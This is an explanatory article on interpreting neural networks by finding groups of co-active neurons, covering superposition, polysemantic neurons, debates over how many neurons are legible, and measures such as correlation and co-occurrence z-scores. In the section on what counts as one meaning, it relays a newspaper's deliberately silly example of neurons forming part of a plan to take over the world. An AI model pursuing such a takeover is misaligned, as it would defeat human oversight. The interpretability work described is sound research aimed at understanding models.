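# Interpreting neural networks by grouping neurons that activate together

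## What it means to read a network through its own neurons

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect every weight, but this explains very little about why the network labelled a photograph "ambulance" or continued a sentence with one word and not another. Interpretability researchers try to explain such outputs by studying what happens inside the network. To do this, they need parts that are small enough to describe and few enough to list, and neurons are one kind of part the network already has. Researchers have long run inputs through networks to see what each neuron responds to, but many neurons are hard to describe simply. One remedy is to compute new parts that replace the neurons. Another is to keep the neurons and look at which ones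 are active together. Researchers who do this are guessing that a group of neurons may have a clearer meaning or function than any single neuron in it.

### What a neuron computes

In a convolutional network, the usual kind of image network, a neuron is one channel of a layer. The channel takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the previous layer's output, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this with the same weights at every position in the image. Its activation is therefore a map with one number per position, which researchers often reduce to an average or a maximum. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Zeiler and Fergus inspected an early image classifier in 2014 and found edge detectors in the first layers and responses to increasingly complex patterns in deeper layers.

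A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, h, for each token. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The layers in between, called MLP or feed-forward layers, process each token's vector separately, and the neurons are in these. For neuron j,

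aⱼ = σ(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

and the layer as a whole adds to the residual stream

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + c.

Here wⱼ is the vector of the neuron's input weights, bⱼ and c are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The dot product measures how far h points in the direction wⱼ. If it points far enough, the neuron is active and contributes a fixed vector vⱼ scaled by its activation aⱼ. Setting aⱼ to zero removes only that term from the layer's output, so researchers can switch off one neuron, or fifty, without changing anything else in the layer. The effect on later layers is less simple because they are nonlinear too.

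Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which the activation is the product of two such readings of h. The output formula stays the same, but activations can now be negative, so researchers must decide whether "active" means a large positive value or a large magnitude of either sign.

Language models have many neurons, typically about four times as many in each MLP layer as the residual stream has dimensions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. That is 14,336 per layer, or about 459,000 across the model's 32 layers.

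### Why the neuron axes are special

The activations of one layer on one token form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A set of axes for a space is called a basis. The choice of basis is usually a matter of convenience, because rotating the axes changes the points' coordinates but doesn't move the points. So it is fair to ask why anyone should study the neuron axes rather than another set that mixes the neurons.

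The individual coordinates of the residual stream h have no special meaning. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

The inside of an MLP layer is different, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation has changed the result, and adjusting the neighbouring matrices cannot in general repair it. The network's arithmetic therefore distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them.

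The activations aⱼ have this status, but the layer's output does not, because it is already a sum of vectors in the residual stream. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, they needed roughly a hundred times fewer units using the activations than using coordinates of the output.

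A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. It is therefore sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but the answer may not be simple.

### Neurons with several meanings

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron with a single meaning is monosemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* discusses what appears to be the same Inception neuron and notes that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain it.

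Calling a neuron polysemantic relies on a human judgement that the concepts it responds to are unrelated. A network may use a concept for which people have no word, and a neuron that tracks it would look polysemantic to them. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, for any neuron whose strongest inputs seem unrelated.

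The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions for them. (In this literature, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though no definition satisfies everyone.) A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, others that overlap with it also appear slightly present.

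Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement in a network small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of features, each of which is zero most of the time. The network has to compress the list into fewer numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping only the most important features, as many as it has dimensions, and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it still drops the surplus if features are common, but if they are rare it represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, five equally important features, each present on 5% of inputs, are arranged in two dimensions as the corners of a regular pentagon.

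Suppose the five directions have length one and a single feature is present with strength 1. Reading back along each direction gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for the two on the far side. ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A small negative b removes the 0.31s, and slightly longer vectors make up for what b subtracts from the true value. The scheme fails when two features from opposite sides are present together, because each then reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and almost disappears. But if the features occur independently, two or more of them coincide on only about 2% of inputs. The network makes errors on those inputs, but it can represent five features instead of two.

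That toy model has no neurons in the strict sense, because its two hidden values can be rotated without changing the output. A second version, with ten features and five neurons, puts a ReLU on the hidden layer too. In this version features line up with neurons, and some neurons represent a single feature. As the features get rarer, more neurons become polysemantic, and a feature typically corresponds to a set of neurons. This is about the nearest thing to a theoretical argument for looking at groups. The argument is weak because the hidden ReLU serves no useful purpose in that model, and Elhage and colleagues picked the best of a thousand training runs for each picture. They also say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks.

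Whether large language models use superposition, and how much, is still open. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. The simplest case is a layer with two neurons and two features whose directions run along the diagonals. Both neurons then respond to both features, yet there are no more features than neurons, and a single rotation would separate them. (Under superposition no rotation could, as there would be too many features to go round.)

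Bricken and colleagues describe a case that no rotation helps with. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on a quarter of the inputs and splits its probability evenly among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. This result depends on the loss function being cross-entropy, which is what language models are trained with. No method based on groups can resolve the ambiguity where only one neuron is on at a time, because nothing else in the layer distinguishes A from B.

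### Learned dictionaries, and doing without them

If features are directions that mix neurons, one response is to go and find the directions. A learned dictionary approximates each vector of activations a as

a ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are directions in the space of neurons and z is a sparse code, a list of coefficients of which nearly all are zero. (Some versions add a constant vector.) D usually has many more columns than there are neurons. Sparsity is what makes the problem solvable at all, since without it countless different codes would produce the same activations. The common way to fit a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes z from a and then rebuilds a from z, with a penalty during training for using many coefficients at once. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and fitted dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions, using eight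 billion recorded activation vectors.

Reading a network "without learning a new basis" means leaving out D, or equivalently setting D to the identity matrix. The code z then equals a, so the reconstruction is trivially exact. This rules out sparse autoencoders and older techniques such as principal component analysis, which also replaces the neurons with mixtures of them. Researchers can still count, correlate, cluster and take gradients, as long as the result is a list of neurons.

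A neuron group is part of the original network, so an experimenter can switch it off there directly. A dictionary is a second model laid over the first, and it leaves some of the network's activity unexplained, which Arora and colleagues count as a drawback. But a dictionary can split one neuron's activity among several directions, while a group must include all of a neuron's activity. If the cat-and-car neuron joins a group of cat neurons, the group also includes its response to cars.

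### From activations to groups

Methods for finding groups differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them follow the same five steps.

1. Choose the inputs. This is the probing dataset, and it limits everything afterwards: neurons that work together on Korean will not show it on English text.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record the activation of every neuron, for each token, image or patch of an image.
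3. Score pairs of neurons by how much they are active together. The score has to allow for how often each is active anyway. Two neurons that are each active on a tenth of the inputs will coincide on one input in a hundred by pure chance.
4. Form groups from the scores, with a clustering algorithm or by treating the neurons as a network of their own and looking for densely linked regions. Someone has to decide here how fine the groups should be.
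5. Label the groups and test them. The label usually comes from looking at the inputs on which a group is most active. The tests use fresh inputs, ablation (setting the group's activations to zero or some other fixed value) and comparison with random groups of the same size.

Shilov and colleagues carried out all the steps on ten million passages of text. In the second step, they recorded attributions rather than activations, which others record. Attributions are estimates of how much each neuron's activation affected the model's next word.

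People want different things from the groups that result, and arguments about whether grouping "works" go wrong when they run these together.

One test of a group is whether its neurons respond to the same thing. If twenty neurons are all active on pictures of wheels and on little else, the group has a shared meaning, which new pictures can confirm. This meaning concerns only the inputs that activate the neurons, so it would hold even if they had no effect on the rest of the network.

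Another question is whether the group makes the meaning of a single neuron clearer. If the cat-and-car neuron is active along with several neurons that respond to fur and whiskers, the input probably contains a cat, whereas if it is active along with neurons for headlights and bumpers, the input probably contains a car. The other neurons can resolve the ambiguity even when they respond to different things, as the fur and whisker neurons do. But the neuron must be able to belong to different groups on different inputs, which is impossible with a method that puts every neuron in exactly one group.

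The last question is whether the model uses the group, which only intervention can answer. Shilov and colleagues test whether removing a group changes the model's prediction, and whether keeping the group while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserves it. One of their groups, six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an", passes both tests on most sentences they tried. A group can pass such tests even if it can't be described in words. Neurons with an obvious shared meaning may also be dispensable, because other neurons carry the same information or nothing later in the network depends on it.

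## How well single neurons can be read one at a time

How much grouping neurons can add depends on how well people can read them one at a time. Estimates of the share of neurons that make sense on their own range from 1.7%, in a 2023 automated study at OpenAI, to roughly 90%, which Nick Cammarata proposed for a newer model in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The newer model may well be easier to read, but the two figures also measure different things, and much of the dispute about them is about what counts as reading a neuron.

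### Neurons against random directions

The nonlinearity gives training a reason to line meanings up with neurons, which doesn't prove that training does so. Bau, Zhou and colleagues checked this for image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled a large set of images in which people had marked where each of about 1,200 concepts appears, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron they kept only the positions where its activation was in its own top 0.5%, enlarged that map to the size of the image, and compared the highlighted area with the area of each concept:

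IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them),

with both counts taken over the whole set of images. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score passed 0.04. That is a low bar. If the two areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels, so a neuron can pass as a lamp detector while most of what it highlights is something else.

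For the rotation test, Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. They replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them, which amounts to rotating the axes, and scored the mixtures in the same way. The rotation loses no information, and a linear classifier that reads the rotated layer can do exactly as well as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. The low threshold for counting as a detector applied equally to neurons and mixtures, so it can't explain the drop. The result shows only that neurons match human concepts much better than random directions do. Some other carefully chosen set of directions might match them better still.

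### Features in one neuron and features in several

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested whether single neurons in language models represent properties of the text. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict such a property from the model's activations. An ordinary probe can read every neuron in a layer, but they limited theirs to k neurons and varied k. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron represents the property. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the property is spread across several neurons.

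"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested for more than a hundred properties in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some neurons in the middle layers appeared to specialise in one property of the context, such as the text being in French. In early layers, no single neuron responded only to a common phrase like "social security". Several neurons each responded to it and to many unrelated phrases, so only their combined activity identified it.

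The second pattern is the best early evidence that groups of neurons can carry meanings that single neurons lack. However, the researchers had to supply the list of properties, so they could only find what they had thought to look for. Also, a probe shows that information is present in the neurons, but not that the model uses it.

### OpenAI's automated explanations

Later in 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did without the list. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 first read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only the explanation, it estimated the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

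About 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half of the variance in their activations. The test was favourable because half the passages activated the neuron strongly. On randomly drawn passages, only about 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7.

A neuron may score low because it has no short description, because GPT-4 missed a description that exists, or because GPT-4 found the description but made poor estimates from it. Human readers also struggled at the time. Cammarata recalls that when Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Results like these helped turn researchers towards learned dictionaries.

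### The cat-and-car neuron read again

Cammarata started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. By 2026 he was working at Goodfire, an American company that studies the internals of AI models, and had changed his mind about both the project and the paper.

*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes a long passage in which Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of images and spending a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. His answer was a V shape, because a cat's face narrows to a point and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. If that is right, the neuron should respond to other V shapes and ignore cats and cars without one. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* lists fox faces and V-shaped flames among the things that activate it. Hindustan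 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and says that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. These are selected examples, but they include objects nobody would have listed under "cats and cars", and a good description should predict such cases.

According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata made the new reading more modest on 30 October, revising the essay to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. So the neuron is no longer good evidence that networks pack unrelated things together at random, but its activation alone still doesn't show whether it is responding to a cat or a car. That ambiguity is the practical difficulty in forming groups, and it is the same whether the two responses share a shape or nothing at all.

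Cammarata claims more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, the network this neuron comes from. In *Zoom In*, he and his co-authors showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the right form.

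When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied Inception v1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After retraining the network with more modern architectural choices but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated concepts to share them, neurons in the smaller versions should mix unrelated concepts more often. Instead, he found that they represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several specialised ones. This is his most direct evidence against superposition, though it concerns one family of image networks and relies on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

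To explain the mixtures that remain, he proposes a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to inputs related to those it already responds to, and then to inputs related to the new ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look polysemantic on its own, but someone who had followed it through training could explain every step.

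### What a pole is

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. The idea matters because Qwen3 uses gated neurons. With two weight vectors gⱼ and uⱼ, the activation is

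aⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · h) × (uⱼ · h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first factor is the gate. If gⱼ · h is well below zero, SiLU returns a value near zero and the neuron barely activates. If gⱼ · h is large and positive, the gate is open and the activation takes the sign of uⱼ · h. The neuron adds its output vector vⱼ to the residual stream when that sign is positive and subtracts it when the sign is negative. Because these contributions are opposite and may occur on quite different text, it is reasonable to describe them separately.

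The Qwen3 figure counts poles rather than neurons, so a neuron with one job on its positive pole and another on its negative pole contributes two successes, although the neuron as a whole has two jobs. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles had a single main job, about 81% of neurons would have a single main job on each side.

A third figure allows a more direct comparison with 2023 because it is for the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the model have one main meaning.

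| Audit | What was counted | What a neuron or pole had to do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | have a short explanation from which GPT-4 could estimate activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons drawn at random | have one main meaning, in the judgement of a researcher with AI tools | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | poles | have one main job, with related offshoots allowed | roughly 90% |

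The tools and the test changed between the 1.7% and 70% results, but the model did not. Sampling error can't explain the rise either, since a sample of 500 neurons gives the share to within about four percentage points. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, because knowing that it concerns the *Titanic* is not enough to predict how active it will be on each word of a passage about the ship. thezvi, who considers the essay an important advance, points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

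Some of the improvement in tools is real, though. Cammarata describes a language model neuron that responds mainly to text about the *Titanic* but also appeared to respond to unrelated text. Many of these seemingly unrelated cases turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". The automated tool had missed the connection because it looked only at the text before each token.

### What counts as one meaning

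Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the sparse probing study, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, his main objection is that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The definition leaves room for disagreement about recursive generalization, in which each extension of a neuron only has to resemble the one before it. After a few steps, the first and last may have nothing in common. The "do it yourself" neuron is a success for a person who accepts this chain as one meaning, but not for one who wants a description that fits every input and could tell those inputs from others. A determined reader can also find something in common in almost any set of examples. Bau and colleagues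 guarded against this by applying one fixed rule to both neurons and random mixtures, and an audit that depends on human or AI judgement needs such a comparison even more.

Cammarata concedes much of this. He writes that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts, on the layer, and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. He says he included an overall figure partly because early readers felt lost without one. He thinks why several things share a neuron matters more than how many things there are.

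Cammarata wants to know whether the network combined things for a reason that people can find, and his observations of neurons during training are directly relevant to this. Nanda questions whether the resulting description is specific enough to count as a single meaning, and this objection succeeds against the headline percentages.

Nanda's second objection would hold even if every description were precise. Hindustan Times reports his worry that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. In the newspaper's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Descriptions of single neurons do not cover such combinations, and there are far too many to go through. The neurons of GPT-2 XL alone form about 47 billion pairs. Recording which neurons are active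 together greatly reduces the number, but this method also misses any combination that never occurs in the probing dataset.

In parts of the essay that thezvi quotes, Cammarata compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. He therefore expects completeness to come from mapping a whole network, which he suggests may be easier than understanding only the parts that look important. He also suggests that such mapping might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative. Nobody has yet mapped a large language model in this way.

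### Predicting a neuron from its description

One way to avoid the argument over definitions is to ask what a description lets people predict. Cammarata and four colleagues did this the following month in a technical companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

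They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters by setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that most of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations, roughly those in the top or bottom 3% of its range. This helps Cammarata's case, because the strongest activations are also the easiest to describe.

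Like Nanda, they note that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted its activations by the function it was serving in the circuit, rather than by whether the activating texts seemed similar. Most neurons had a single function, or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

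AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easiest of the tests, since random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject and a vague description may be enough. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This shows that a description correctly identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that it is complete.

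The remaining test is the closest to OpenAI's of 2023. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with estimates made token by token from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is a much more demanding test than having a reader judge whether a neuron has one main meaning, and the result is the best support so far for the claim that neurons in a recent model are legible. The 73% still can't be compared with the earlier study's 1.7%, because it measures repaired damage rather than correlation and leaves out the weaker activations.

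Two objections concern how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The second objection is that Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token in the model they studied. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

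The other objection is that descriptions based on ordinary text may fail on other kinds of input without anyone noticing. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that much of the reason for studying a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and asks whether the descriptions hold up on nonsense text, attempts to get round a model's safety training, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

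### Reading what a neuron writes

All of these descriptions are at least partly about when a neuron is active. A neuron always contributes the same vector, scaled by its activation, so it can also be described by the words that vector makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but on both prompts the neuron contributes "John", a name that an existing automated description of the neuron doesn't mention.

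Shone and Dunlap looked at contributions in this way and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure describes single occasions, so it doesn't show how many different uses one neuron may have over a large body of text.

In Part 2 of the same work, they also tested whether such readings are useful. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single-neuron reading in general currently seems to recover real information without any training, but to miss some that a purpose-built method would catch.

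### Legible and mixed neurons in a group

Grouping neurons is useful even when single neurons are legible. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token, and some of what a model knows is visible only across several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. Arora and colleagues found that researchers can trace how a model produces an answer through circuits of neurons, using about as few units as sparse autoencoders require.

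Neurons that can be read individually make groups easier to label and check. If one neuron in a group responds to whiskers, another to fur and another to pointed ears, a reader can guess that the group represents cats before looking at any images, and can spot a neuron that does not belong.

Strongly mixed neurons cause problems earlier, when the groups form. Suppose cats appear in 1% of images and cars in a different 1%. One neuron is active only on cats, another only on cars, and a third on both. The first two are almost uncorrelated, but the mixed neuron has a correlation of about 0.7 with each of them. A method that must put every neuron in exactly one group therefore has no good basis for choosing where to put the mixed neuron. A method that links any two neurons whose correlation is above some threshold, such as 0.5, may do worse, joining the cat and car neurons into one group because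 both are linked to the mixed neuron. One possible remedy is to split a neuron's inputs into several meanings first, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does. Another is to allow a neuron to belong to several groups.

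## Measuring which neurons are active together

A correlation such as the 0.7 between the mixed neuron and the cat neuron comes from comparing two neurons' activations on the same inputs. Researchers store these activations in an activation matrix, which has one row per neuron and one column per input. The entry xᵢₛ is the activation of neuron i on input s. Neurons with similar rows are candidates for a group. The measured similarity depends on the formula used to compare the rows and on earlier decisions about what a column represents and how to convert activations into entries.

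### Tokens, patches and whole texts

In a language model, a column can stand for a single token or a whole text. For example, a neuron that responds to quantities and one that responds to ingredients are both active in recipes, but rarely on the same token, so the matrix links them only if its columns are whole texts. Whole texts are better for finding neurons that respond to the same subject, and single tokens are better for finding neurons that respond to the same word or construction. Shilov and colleagues record activations only at the final token of each prompt, to find which neurons matter for the prediction the model makes there.

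In image networks, researchers can similarly measure whether neurons are active together across whole images or at particular positions within them. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses positions to find neurons that detect the same concept. If two neurons in a layer are strongly active in the same parts of the same images, they may both be detecting a dog's face. A neuron that detects dogs' tails often responds to the same images, but in a different place. Park and colleagues treat faces and tails as related concepts and measure that relation separately.

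When each input is a whole text or image, the activation matrix has one number for each neuron and input, so researchers have to pool a neuron's activations within each input. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, average the size of a neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) instead uses the maximum over each image.

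The choice between averaging a neuron's activations over a text and taking their maximum matters most for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one token out of 200 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.05, the same as for a neuron that stays at 0.05 throughout, but their maxima are 10 and 0.05. However, a longer text is more likely to contain something that activates any given neuron, so many neurons tend to have higher maxima on long texts. Those neurons then look related even if all they have in common is that their maxima rise with text length.

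### Signs and scales

There is no perfect way to handle the negative activations of gated neurons. Yu and colleagues take absolute values, reasoning that an activation far from zero has a large effect whatever its sign. But this discards the sign, so a neuron that is positive on French and negative on legal text will look active on both and may join a group for either. Averaging the signed values avoids this, but positive and negative activations in the same text can then cancel out.

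Counting only positive activations would miss some neurons. The neuron that contributes "John" in the example from Shone and Dunlap has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Each neuron could instead have two rows, one for positive activations and one for negative. This loses less information, but it doubles the number of rows and roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

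Neurons also differ in scale. An activation of 2 may be exceptional for one neuron and ordinary for another. The usual correction is to convert each row to z-scores,

(xᵢₛ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron i over all the inputs. Yu and colleagues do this after averaging over tokens. (Their printed formula subtracts σᵢ where it should subtract μᵢ, apparently a misprint.) Every neuron then has the same spread, including neurons that do almost nothing. If a neuron's activation never moves more than a thousandth from zero, z-scoring stretches those tiny movements until they look as large as anyone else's.

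### Deciding when a neuron is active

Some measures depend only on whether a neuron is active, regardless of the size of its activation. To decide which neurons count as active, researchers can set a fixed threshold or rank activations and keep the top k. The two ways of ranking have different consequences.

Park and colleagues first list the k images that activate each neuron most. The lists are all the same length, so a neuron that responds to half of all images has no advantage over one that responds to a few. But if a neuron responds to fewer than k images, the rest of its list is noise.

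For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues instead list the top five neurons in each layer, ranked by attribution. Some neurons appear on far more lists than others. Five of a layer's 14,336 neurons is a far smaller share than the 7.8% of expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept, though the two shares aren't directly comparable because the models and rankings differ. Listing five neurons per layer can find the strongest relationships, but it can't account for everything the layer is doing.

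### Four measures of similarity

The most common measure is Pearson correlation, which asks whether two neurons rise above and fall below their own averages on the same inputs:

rᵢⱼ = Σₛ (xᵢₛ − μᵢ)(xⱼₛ − μⱼ) / √[Σₛ (xᵢₛ − μᵢ)² × Σₛ (xⱼₛ − μⱼ)²].

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores each neuron's average level and scale, so z-scoring each neuron's activations first doesn't change it. It is sensitive to extreme values. For example, if two unrelated neurons have activations that normally vary by about 1, a single input out of 1,000 that drives both to 50 raises their correlation to about 0.7.

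Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction:

cosᵢⱼ = Σₛ xᵢₛxⱼₛ / √[Σₛ xᵢₛ² × Σₛ xⱼₛ²].

Cosine similarity ignores scale but not the average level. Two neurons that hover around 5 and vary independently by about 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a correlation of zero. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) uses cosine similarity to arrange neurons on a map, linking the 7.5% of pairs that are most similar. That percentage was an empirical choice, and a rule of this kind links the same number of pairs whether or not the similarities mean much, even in a network whose neurons are active at random.

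Jaccard overlap compares sets of inputs. If Tᵢ is the set of inputs on which neuron i is active, or its list of top inputs, then

Jᵢⱼ = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / |Tᵢ ∪ Tⱼ|,

the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ignores how strongly the neurons respond within the sets, and everything they do outside them. It also makes no allowance for the overlap that chance alone would produce.

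A co-occurrence z-score makes that allowance. Suppose neuron i is active on nᵢ of N inputs, neuron j on nⱼ, and both together on c. The null hypothesis is that the neurons keep their frequencies but have nothing to do with each other, as if someone had shuffled the inputs on which one of them is active. The number of shared inputs then follows what statisticians call a hypergeometric distribution, and

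z = (c − E) / S, with E = nᵢnⱼ / N and S² = nᵢnⱼ(N − nᵢ)(N − nⱼ) / [N²(N − 1)].

E is the number of shared inputs expected by chance, and S is the typical deviation from E. The score ignores how strongly the neurons activate and treats every input as independent evidence. Independence is a poor assumption for tokens, because a thousand tokens from one contract are closer to one piece of evidence about legal language than to a thousand. Recording only one token per text avoids most of this problem.

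### The popularity confound

These measures can disagree about which neurons belong together. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 inputs through a network. Neurons A and B are each active on 100 of them, and together on 40. Neurons C and D are each active on 500, and together on 270. Treating each neuron as simply on or off gives these results:

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which both are active | 40 | 270 |
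| Number expected by chance | 10 | 250 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Co-occurrence z-score | 10.5 | 2.5 |

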